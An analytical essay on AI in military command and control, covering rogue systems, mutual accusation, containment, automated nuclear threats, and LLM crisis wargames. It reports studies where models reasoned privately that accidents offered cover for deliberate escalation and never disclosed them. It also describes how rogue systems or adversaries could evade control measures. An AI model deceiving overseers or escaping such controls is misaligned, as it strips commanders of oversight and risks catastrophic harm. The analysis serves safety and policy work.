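In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) question whether a military is better off letting an AI decide on deadly force with 99% confidence when the remaining 1% would probably have irreversible strategic consequences.

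By the threshold rule, 99% confidence that an order is genuine is enough to obey it only if obeying a false order would do less than 99 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one. A mistaken attack that starts a major war could easily do more harm than that. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If a force makes 100 such decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

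Simpson and colleagues also question where the 99% comes from. In their simplified example, a program has learned to sort enemy behaviour into four groups, one of which is "probable attack". It assigns new data to the nearest group and may calculate its confidence from the distances to the others. Even if the enemy does something entirely new, the program assigns it to one of the four groups, possibly with high confidence. The confidence figure measures how well the data fit the program's model, which may omit something important.

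An enemy can exploit this cheaply. In a 2023 chapter on orders for autonomous weapons, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence. That confidence may be justified in ordinary conditions, but the robot might be looking at cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

Simpson and colleagues describe how AI can lead a headquarters into a "fragility trap". Because AI speeds up the headquarters, commanders delegate more to it, starting with complicated but predictable work and moving on to decisions that need judgement and context. The headquarters performs better in situations like those its models were trained on, but becomes more exposed to rare and disastrous surprises. Frequent retraining doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has data from the next war. Developers can train models on simulated wars, but the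 simulations depend on assumptions about how the enemy will fight.

Simpson and colleagues make a conceptual argument and tested no military system. AI models have become much more capable since 2021, and some may now recognise an unfamiliar situation better than a program that sorts data into four groups. But greater capability doesn't provide data about a war that hasn't happened, and the success of these systems in ordinary operations is weak evidence of how they would perform in such a war.

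Simpson and colleagues argue that in defence against a volley of hypersonic missiles, doing nothing is so dangerous that full AI control may be worth the risk, while a decision to launch a hypersonic attack needs context more than speed. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion. Simpson and colleagues also want the division of work between people and machines to change with circumstances. That is sensible when the systems are sound, but if emergencies give software more authority, a rogue system could gain authority during a dispute by reporting an emergency.

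### Could an enemy switch the force off?

The main objection to holding fire is that an enemy could disable a force by getting one of its AI systems to flag another as rogue. Taking over a well-defended battle-management system is hard, but some strange network traffic might be enough to make a cyber-defence agent flag that system.

The earlier example assumed that two sound systems would accuse each other only once in ten thousand cases. If an enemy could make this happen 5% of the time, the chance that neither system is rogue after a mutual accusation would rise from 0.2% to about 49%. The chance that the less suspect system is sound would rise from 72% to about 85%.

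After an accusation, officers who know about the trick should therefore trust both systems somewhat more than they otherwise would. But 85% is still below the 95% threshold for a strike, so strikes stop anyway, even though both systems are sound in about half of these cases.

If weapons fired by default, an enemy could provoke an attack instead of a shutdown. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) discusses a nuclear version of this risk, in which a third party deliberately causes or escalates a conflict between two nuclear states. A force that launches when in doubt makes this easier. For strikes, where *W* is much larger than *H*, a provoked shutdown is usually less harmful than a provoked attack.

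#### Suspending less, and keeping another way to act

Commanders can reduce the damage by suspending only part of the force for a limited time. They might block strikes that depend on either suspect system for 30 minutes but leave air defence running. An enemy that can provoke a dispute every two hours could still keep those strikes blocked a quarter of the time.

A military could limit how often its weapons can be suspended, for example to four times a day. This would stop an enemy from extending the shutdown indefinitely, but a rogue system could use up the suspensions with minor disputes and then issue a more serious order when none were left to block it.

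A separate channel, such as a voice radio that neither AI system controls, lets an officer approve urgent strikes during a suspension. If the officer can check ten orders an hour and the battle-management system normally sends 200, only 5% of the usual orders will get through, which may be enough for the most urgent. But an enemy that planned the dispute would probably jam the radio at the same time. The channel is also of little use if the officer's information comes from one of the accused systems.

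The force can also go back to manual operation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin considers AI less risky in nuclear systems if engineers can separate it from the rest of the system, so that people and equipment "continue to operate competently even if the AI fails". But if the Maven system has replaced most of the tools that staff once used, they may have nothing to go back to, and they will have had little practice working manually.

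The "antifragile" headquarters proposed by Simpson and colleagues could help here. It would deliberately expose itself to small shocks and learn from them to prepare for larger ones. A commander could switch off the AI without warning during exercises to see what the staff can still do. This would also give a better estimate of *H*, because commanders would learn how much they lose when they stop relying on a disputed system. If a force copes well without AI, a provoked shutdown would do less harm, and its enemies would have less reason to attempt one.

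#### Orders given in advance

Commanders can also decide beforehand what weapons should do in a dispute. The bomber crews' instruction to turn back is one example. British prime ministers also write sealed letters to submarine commanders, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

Devitt proposes a more detailed version for autonomous weapons, the "advance control directive". She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would work through possible situations with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. Their simulations would slow down fast operations, such as cyber defence, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so that people could follow each decision.

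The resulting document would set out which missions and conditions it covers, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep. It would cover what the machine must not do as well as what it may do. For the drone squadron, a directive might read as follows:

- If the two systems revoke each other's authority, lock all weapons.
- Keep sending pictures to headquarters by every available link.
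- Accept a strike order only if two named officers have signed it.
- Return to base after 40 minutes without such an order.

An enemy could still keep the squadron from striking, but the squadron would not obey the rogue system or fly on indefinitely. Technicians would have to store the directive where neither AI system could change it.

Devitt acknowledges "a wealth of evidence" that medical care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and patients can't anticipate every combination of illness and treatment. Military plans have the same weakness. At the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed plan to attack in phases nearly led to disaster for the British.

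Devitt replies that machines are easier to limit than illnesses. An autonomous system will not change its mind about the agreement, and it may be possible to plan well for a small set of functions. This is reasonable for a system that works properly, but a rogue one may not follow the directive, whatever it contains. In a dispute, the directive is useful only if it controls the weapons directly, through a lock or controller that neither accused system can reach.

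Devitt's list of less controversial uses includes rules for rescue robots in mines, smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and autonomous counter-cyber operations. Counter-cyber operations seem a harder case than their place on the list implies. In the hypothetical mutual accusation, a cyber-defence agent tries to disconnect the battle-management system it accuses. A directive allowing the agent to act against intruders would not help anyone determine whether it had found one.

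#### Containment

Commanders can also rely on containment, Torges's term for limiting how much of the force any one system can reach. Containment works only if the separate parts do not share a vulnerability.

Suppose each AI system has a 5% chance of being rogue. If one system directs the entire force, the chance that a rogue system controls everything is 5%. If ten independent systems each direct a tenth, the chance that at least one is rogue rises to about 40%, but the chance that rogue systems control half the force or more falls to about one in 16,000. Dividing control this way makes small losses more frequent but greatly reduces the risk of a catastrophic one. This benefit mostly disappears if the ten systems share a flaw. With a 1% chance of a common-cause failure that turns all of them rogue, the chance of losing the entire force is at least 1%.

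Containment also reduces the effect of a provoked shutdown. If two of the ten systems report each other as unreliable, the other eight can continue.

Containment also lowers *W*, because a false order can do less damage when the system that sends it controls only a few weapons. If the harm from obeying a false strike order fell from 20 to 2, and the harm from ignoring a genuine one stayed at 1, the threshold would fall from 95% to 67%. The force could then act on an order with a 72% chance of being genuine.

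Under containment, ten separate networks would struggle to act as quickly and coherently as one integrated network. Commanders facing a rival with an integrated force may be reluctant to give up that advantage. But of all the replies to the objection, containment depends least on anyone working out what is happening during the dispute.

Some safeguards might reduce the damage even after a launch. Lin argues that an AI system able to launch missiles would be less dangerous if an independent mechanism could disable a missile launched by accident, though he does not suggest that anyone should build such a system. The always/never dilemma applies here too, because an enemy who stole the disabling code could use it on missiles launched deliberately.

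### Automated nuclear threats

Fail-deadly design also has supporters. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American dead hand to deter nuclear attack. Such a system would retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut their communications. One argument for such systems is that hypersonic and stealthy missiles could leave leaders too little time to respond.

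Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a state that uses automation to attack. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the threatening country's own destruction. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up some of the ability to back down, which may make the threat more credible.

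They tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack.

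| Participants | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation. 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% when Putin would decide |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but the difference was not statistically significant |
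| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

The results for members of Parliament are puzzling, because automation made them less willing to defy the threat without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

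The evidence for the theory is moderate. Automation had some effect in all three studies, but not always the same one. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff, which would weaken the threat. Even in the first study, between 42% and 47% of participants supported defying the threat. These were questionnaire answers, and nobody knows how a cabinet would react in a real crisis.

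Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system, and they list its risks. It could fail, as Soviet early warning did in 1983. If it were trained by machine learning, it would have almost no real data on nuclear war to learn from, and engineers might be unable to explain its decisions. People might trust it too much, or have no time to stop a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading erased around a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone. Hackers could also try to start a war through the system or disable it before an attack.

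Lin thinks that in November 1979, an AI that combined all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack on NORAD's screens for a real one. The result probably depends on whether the AI received only NORAD's processed data or was also connected directly to the satellites and radars, which had shown the officers that the attack was not real.

Even a small failure rate could outweigh the benefit of the threat. If an automated system had a 0.1% chance of launching by mistake on each day of a crisis, the chance of an accidental launch over 30 days would be about 3%. A leader would be accepting that risk of nuclear war for a threat that made British politicians about nine points less willing to resist. Some leaders might still accept it, especially if they believed the other side would give in within a day or two.

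A mutual accusation would create another problem for such a leader. Suppose one Russian warning system reported a NATO attack while another reported that the first system was rogue. The launch program would need a rule for this case. If it waited for people to settle the dispute, NATO could try to provoke such a dispute before sending its aircraft, and the threat to launch would be a much weaker deterrent. If it launched anyway, a single rogue warning system could start a nuclear war.

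## How would a rival state react, and could the crisis spread?

If two AI systems in one country each report that the other is rogue, a rival state will probably know nothing about the dispute. Its analysts will see only what the country's forces do, and most of those actions will have both a harmless and a threatening explanation. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the rival sees | How the dispute could cause it | What else could cause it |
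|---|---|---|
| Drones near the border halt and radio traffic drops | Headquarters has suspended both systems | The force is hiding preparations for an attack |
| Officers move to backup communications | Staff no longer trust the main network | Commanders expect the rival to strike the main network |
| Air-defence radars all switch on | The batteries have gone into a fallback mode | The force expects retaliation for something it is about to do |
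| A missile crosses the border | A rogue system launched it | A commander ordered the launch |

A rival that knows where a missile came from still has to work out who was responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions about cyber operations that an AI system starts: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, states that tracing an operation to a government's computers is usually not enough evidence to blame that government.

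A missile is easier to trace than a cyberattack, so most of the doubt will be about who commanded it. But AI could make the tracing harder. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that an attacker might use AI to spread disinformation about who carried out an attack.

### Why a rival might not believe "our system went rogue"

A government that loses control of a military system has good reason to say so, but so does one that attacked on purpose and wants to avoid retaliation. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship in 2026, Beijing would have had to decide whether a chatbot's mistake had really led to the boarding or was just an excuse for it.

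A government's announcement that a launch was a malfunction is weak evidence on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival considers a launch equally likely to be deliberate or unintended. Suppose also that the government would blame a malfunction 80% of the time after an unintended launch and 60% of the time after a deliberate one. By Bayes' theorem, the announcement multiplies the odds that the launch was unintended by 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33, which raises the probability from 50% to only about 57%.

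Now suppose the government also grounds every missile unit in the region, in view of the rival's satellites. It would do this 60% of the time after a real malfunction but only 5% of the time after a deliberate attack, because grounded missiles would leave it exposed to a counter-attack. This multiplies the odds by another factor of 12, and the chance of an unintended launch rises to 94%.

The best evidence is therefore whatever an attacker would be least willing to provide. Besides standing its forces down, a government could:

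- Call the rival before the rival calls, and if possible before the weapon lands.
- Give the rival the weapon's course and speed, or a code that disables it. In *Fail-Safe*, the American president helps Soviet forces to shoot down the bombers.
- Let the rival's technicians examine the logs and the wreckage.

Disclosing the logs is difficult because they would reveal how the force works. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that a standard for blaming states for cyberattacks should exclude classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. Likewise, a rival has little reason to accept logs it cannot examine as proof of innocence. Governments could submit them under seal, as they do with intelligence in international criminal courts, but that requires a neutral body both sides trust and probably more time than a crisis allows.

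If two of a government's AI systems each flag the other as rogue, the government may not know which one is. If it blames system A and weapons under system B then open fire, the rival will stop believing the government. If it admits that it doesn't know, it also admits that it may not control its weapons, which could tempt the rival to strike first. If the rogue system controls the missile units, the government may be unable to stand them down. The safest message is probably a narrow one that the government can keep true: nobody ordered the launch, these units have stopped, and another call will follow in 20 minutes.

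### India's accidental missile launch, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, which landed near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu. According to the Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India Pakistan missile agreement*, this was the first time a cruise missile from one nuclear-armed state had landed in another. The missile had no warhead. Gluck (2022) reports in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* that it damaged civilian property but killed nobody.

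Pakistan's armed forces tracked the missile while it was still well inside India, according to Global Village Space, a Pakistani outlet that drew on their press briefing. It then flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan, and they apparently did not fire at it. A supersonic missile covers that distance in about seven minutes at most, so Pakistani officers had very little time before it landed. But afterwards they knew that only one missile had come and that it had not exploded.

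India had information that Pakistan needed but stayed silent for more than 24 hours. By then, Pakistan had announced the incident and asked for an explanation, according to South Asia Times' *Indian accidental missile launch into Pakistan*. Neither country used any of their several hotlines, including the one between their armies' directors of military operations. On 11 March, India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced a court of enquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

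#### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

Accounts differ on how close Pakistan came to firing back. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Pakistan prepared to launch a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment indicated something was wrong. Gluck found no sign of a public threat to retaliate, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Not much happened after India’s accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan* describes both sides as projecting calm. These accounts can all be true, since a government can prepare a strike in private while staying calm in public, but the evidence for the preparations comes from anonymous sources.

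Pakistan's military spokesman described the missile as "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain its intentions. The Stimson Center gives several reasons why no crisis followed. India publicly expressed regret, including in parliament. A ceasefire that the two armies had renewed in February 2021 was holding, and Pakistan was preoccupied with its border with Afghanistan and India with its border with China.

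Only the expression of regret was communication, and it came late; the rest was luck. An armed missile that killed people during a month of border clashes might have led to a very different decision. India's government later told a court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

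#### Did Pakistan believe the explanation?

Pakistan's foreign office called India's response inadequate and demanded a joint investigation. India investigated on its own and dismissed the officers involved. Some Pakistani analysts never accepted that the launch was an accident. Kazmi rules out an accident and considers deliberate targeting most likely. Analysts at CISS, a Pakistani research centre, suggest that Indian air force personnel may have wanted to lure Pakistan into mobilising or to test its air defences. They argue that this would explain why nobody used the hotline.

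These analysts have shown a possible motive but have not proved that anyone gave an order. They do show that silence can do harm. A rival expects a call after a real accident, so each hour without one makes it harder to believe that it was an accident.

India's explanation was also easier to support than a claim about a rogue AI system would be. India could point to one missile, one maintenance session and particular officers. A government with two suspect AI systems might need months to find the cause, and it would have nobody obvious to dismiss. The BrahMos incident also ended after one missile, whereas a rogue system might launch another while officials were still apologising for the first.

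### Automated systems that react to each other

The rival may also use AI to interpret what it sees, and its systems may respond before anyone contacts the other side. The usual example of such fast automated reactions is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9%, with much of the drop occurring within minutes.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes how the crash developed. Somebody sold a very large number of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, another share index. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed the contracts back and forth as prices fell. Each program traded to avoid its own losses, and together they drove prices down further. Human investors then sold as well, which made the fall worse. The full cause is still disputed.

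A toy model shows why small differences in how systems react can matter a lot. Suppose two countries' systems take turns responding to each other, once a second, and each response is 10% stronger than the last move. After 60 responses, the moves are about 300 times as strong as the first (1.1⁶⁰). If each response were 10% weaker instead, the exchange would fade almost to nothing. Human staffs who followed the 10%-stronger rule once a day would take two months to reach the same point, and somebody would probably question the rule before then.

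The analogy with war fails in several ways, most of which make war more dangerous. No authority can halt both sides of a war the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a market crash costs only money. Traders also want to profit from one another rather than destroy each other, so a trading halt does not usually decide who survives.

Physical war moves more slowly than electronic trading, which leaves some time to intervene. A trading program can sell a million contracts without moving anything, while a drone has to fly to its target and a ship may need days to arrive. This is less true of cyberattacks, jamming and missiles already within range.

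### Could a third party start the war?

The idea of catalytic nuclear war dates from the Cold War, when people feared that a small nuclear power might deliberately provoke a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson (2021) argues that new technology makes such a war more plausible, for three connected reasons.

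1. The third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. It could use AI-assisted cyberattacks to make a state's early-warning satellites and radars report something false.
2. Such an attack is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today, but AI and autonomy are likely to make it easier.
3. People who face too much information and unfamiliar technology rely more on fast, intuitive judgement, so they are more likely to act on the deception.

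In Johnson's example from 2016, which involved no hacking, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then denied the report.

A third party could exploit mutual accusation in a similar way. It might plant evidence that makes two of one country's AI systems accuse each other, and further evidence that blames a neighbour for the intrusion. The first country would then halt part of its force and suspect the neighbour, which would see forces halting and commanders switching networks. Neither government would have a reason to look for a third party.

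The argument shows that a catalytic nuclear war is possible, not that it is likely. None has ever happened, and a false tweet is far from enough to cause a launch order. The attacker would have to deceive several separate sensors and the people who compare them, which the random faults at NORAD in 1980 did not do. It would also have to expect to escape both the war and the blame. The danger is greatest where a state sends all its warning data through one AI platform.

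### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers study how AI systems might act in a crisis by having language models play through simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early example. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) uses a more detailed nuclear game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) challenges the usual interpretation of both studies.

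| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | League and Dawson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Eight countries, all run by the same model | Two nuclear powers | Two nuclear powers, Red and Blue |
| Models | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Language-model players |
| Size | 14 turns in each of three scenarios, run repeatedly | 21 games, 329 turns, seven scenarios | Three set-ups, a few runs each |
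| Moves | 27 listed actions | 30 listed options, from surrender to nuclear war | Free-form |
| Nuclear use | Rare | Tactical weapons in 95% of games | Only when Red had an explicit objective |

Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated, often suddenly, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Those models are now several generations old, and the researchers warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

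In Payne's game, both sides moved at once. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, not even a symbolic concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a test without a deadline would have greatly understated the risk it posed.

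#### Accidents that looked deliberate

One part of Payne's game resembles the problem of a rogue system. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with something one to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Two of them turned a choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

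The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponent about an accident, but none did so explicitly. In some games, a model reasoned privately that the accident was useful cover for a later deliberate escalation. The opponents interpreted the accidents as aggression. Payne compares this to the human bias of blaming others' actions on their character and overlooking their circumstances.

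In this game, however, assuming the worst was often reasonable. By a rough count from Payne's percentages, models went well beyond their announced moves about 105 times. Even if all 46 accidents were among those cases, more than half of them were deliberate. The game also cannot show whether an opponent would have believed an honest admission, because no model made one.

#### Do the models escalate, or do the games?

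League and Dawson placed Red and Blue in a border crisis and let both choose their own aims. The two sides avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third set-up, in which Red had instructions to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may drive escalation more than anything in the models. Panda and Andrew Reddie suggest instead that models escalate because they learn from texts full of threats and deterrence theory. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs aren't enough to decide between the two explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves, and they don't know which difference mattered.

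Payne's rules partly support their suspicion. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. But this is only partly comforting, because armies also give their systems objectives, and resolving a dispute on the army's own terms is a fairly normal one.

#### Why these games cannot show that a model is safe

Games can reveal dangers but can't rule them out. Suppose a model plays 300 games without using a nuclear weapon. It could still be a model that uses one in as many as about 1% of games, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of playing 300 games without using one. That upper limit applies only to crises like those in the games.

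The results also change with details that should not matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier findings that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes the models' decisions. Payne's games were all in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out, and a model might show more or less restraint in another language. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), an explicit reference to alignment testing changed how models judged wars, for example by making the probability of success and domestic support less influential.

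*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model in military use will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. These three studies also tested models that are no longer the latest, and none tested a system that an armed force uses.

The main limitation of these games is that they test escalation between states, and none included a country with two AI systems that each reported the other as rogue. A game with such a country could make one of its two systems rogue in some runs, show the rival only the movements of the country's forces, and measure how often the rival attacked.

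### Hotlines, notification and pauses

The 2022 launch shows that getting states to use a hotline is harder than installing one. In February 2021, India and Pakistan promised to use the hotline between their directors of military operations for any "unforeseen situation or misunderstanding". Neither country used it thirteen months later, when a stray missile created such a situation.

The United States and China are now setting up their own channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced it after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but the quoted passages do not define an incident. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy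 (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In November, Trump and Xi agreed to keep people in charge of major military AI decisions, though neither side has explained how, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In a mutual accusation, an incident line would need to work without either suspect system, and the officer on duty would need permission to call before anyone knows the cause. Otherwise the call will wait for an investigation, and the rival will have to guess what the silence means. Regular practice calls would help, since an officer who has never used the line may hesitate to use it in a crisis. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that communication substantially affected how language models played strategic games, but cautions that such experiments cannot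 replace history or studies of people.

#### What should a state have to report?

A duty to notify could reduce the officer's hesitation. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) covers triggers and thresholds for such a duty and draws on existing rules, including the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

If states had to report every accusation between AI systems, they would constantly reveal weaknesses and soon stop complying. A better trigger might be an effect that the other side can see, such as an unplanned launch or a sudden halt near a border. The state could then report it without first deciding whether the cause was a fault, an intruder or a rogue system, which matters because the tools for telling these apart are immature. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for matching responses to such events,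 acknowledges that it does not explain how to tell whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. It also leaves out international coordination.

India and Pakistan already notify each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement. After the 2022 misfire, analysts proposed extending it to cruise missiles, but two years later the governments had not done so. According to the Stimson Center, India did not want to concede Pakistan's criticisms or treat its cruise missiles as equivalent to nuclear ones. Notice of tests would have done little in 2022, since nobody can give advance notice of an accident. CASS, another Pakistani research centre, more usefully proposed removing real target coordinates from missiles during maintenance and training. This would reduce the harm from a mistaken launch even if the two governments did not contact each other.

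#### Could both sides agree to pause?

After the flash crash, American stock markets introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which briefly halt trading when a price moves too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version. A treaty would define a measure of escalation based on things like the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too quickly, AI systems on both sides would suspend or reduce offensive action while their sensors kept running.

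Each side would have to run its own circuit breaker and trust the other to do the same, even though neither could easily check what the other's software would do. An aggressor could stay just below the limit that triggers a pause, or seize territory quickly and then benefit from the pause. A rogue system might ignore the pause, and a third party might trigger one on purpose.

A pause that each side can observe from outside is more realistic. For example, both states could agree to keep armed drones at least 30 kilometres from the border for an hour after a hotline call. Each side could confirm this by radar without inspecting the other's software. If one country's drones failed to withdraw, the rival would at least know which ones to prepare for, and the country that had lost control of them could help shoot them down.

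## Do current rules and tests say who decides?

None of the main public rules on military AI specifies which system an officer should follow when the officer's two AI systems have each reported the other as rogue. Most cover the moment of firing, and few cover the information that leads to it. Classified orders may go further, especially for nuclear forces.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an internal policy that is binding inside the department, but the department can rewrite it. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

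The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the omission was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

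The rule on ending an attack comes closest to covering a dispute. A weapon must complete its attack within limits on time, area and other factors that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. A drone with two valid and opposite orders cannot determine what its commander intends, so a cautious engineer would design it to stop or request input. But the rule does not clearly require this, since a strike on the bridge could still fall within the commander's limits. The rogue system may also control what the operator sees on screen when responding to the drone's request.

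The directive mainly aims to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition fits a weapon that goes astray better than it fits a misled officer. If a rogue system convinces an officer that an empty warehouse is an arms depot, the weapon destroys what the officer meant it to destroy, and the definition arguably doesn't apply unless the strike also causes unacceptable collateral damage.

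The directive also does not make holding fire the general answer. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, and explicitly rejects "never engaging targets" as the goal.

#### The two accused systems are probably exempt

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities or to systems that are not weapon systems. In the running example of mutual accusation, it clearly covers the drones but exempts the cyber-defence agent as a cyberspace capability. It probably also exempts the battle-management system as a non-weapon system, unless the department treats that system as part of the drones it directs.

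This gap matters more than any missing detail about weapons, because the Pentagon's publicly known uses of frontier AI models are in planning, intelligence and targeting, where the directive mostly does not apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the battle-management system under the directive, but the cyber-defence agent would still be exempt.

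#### Reviews and waivers

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt. The directive requires testers to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which could include a dispute with another system, but it does not specifically require them to test for such disputes.

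In cases of urgent military need, any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The waiver does not remove the separate requirement for human judgement. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress has required the department to report each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. A waiver lets the department field a weapon sooner but does not cover what a commander should do if the weapon's orders conflict.

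### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 review process as current, and by early December there was no public sign of a new text. A classified annex to the memorandum was also due by 3 September, and outsiders cannot know whether it covers disputes between systems.

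The memorandum partly answers this by defining the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority passes. If only individuals hold authority, neither accused system can outrank the other, and each can only pass on what a person has decided. The squadron should then obey that person, but it may hear from them only through one of the two systems.

Its definition of controllability is less helpful. A system is controllable if someone or something can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed", and the definition does not require a person to do so. A cyber-defence agent that disconnects a battle-management system seems to fit this definition, whether or not the agent is rogue.

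The memorandum does rank the government above its suppliers. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a force from losing its software during a battle. It also means a developer that discovers its model has gone rogue must persuade officials before stopping it.

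Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that only recommend targets. He also warned that an adversary might trigger such incidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded too quickly. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under Directive 3000.09. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which can attack without further human input. The official added that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. This establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but an operator who receives two contradictory reports still has to decide which one to believe.

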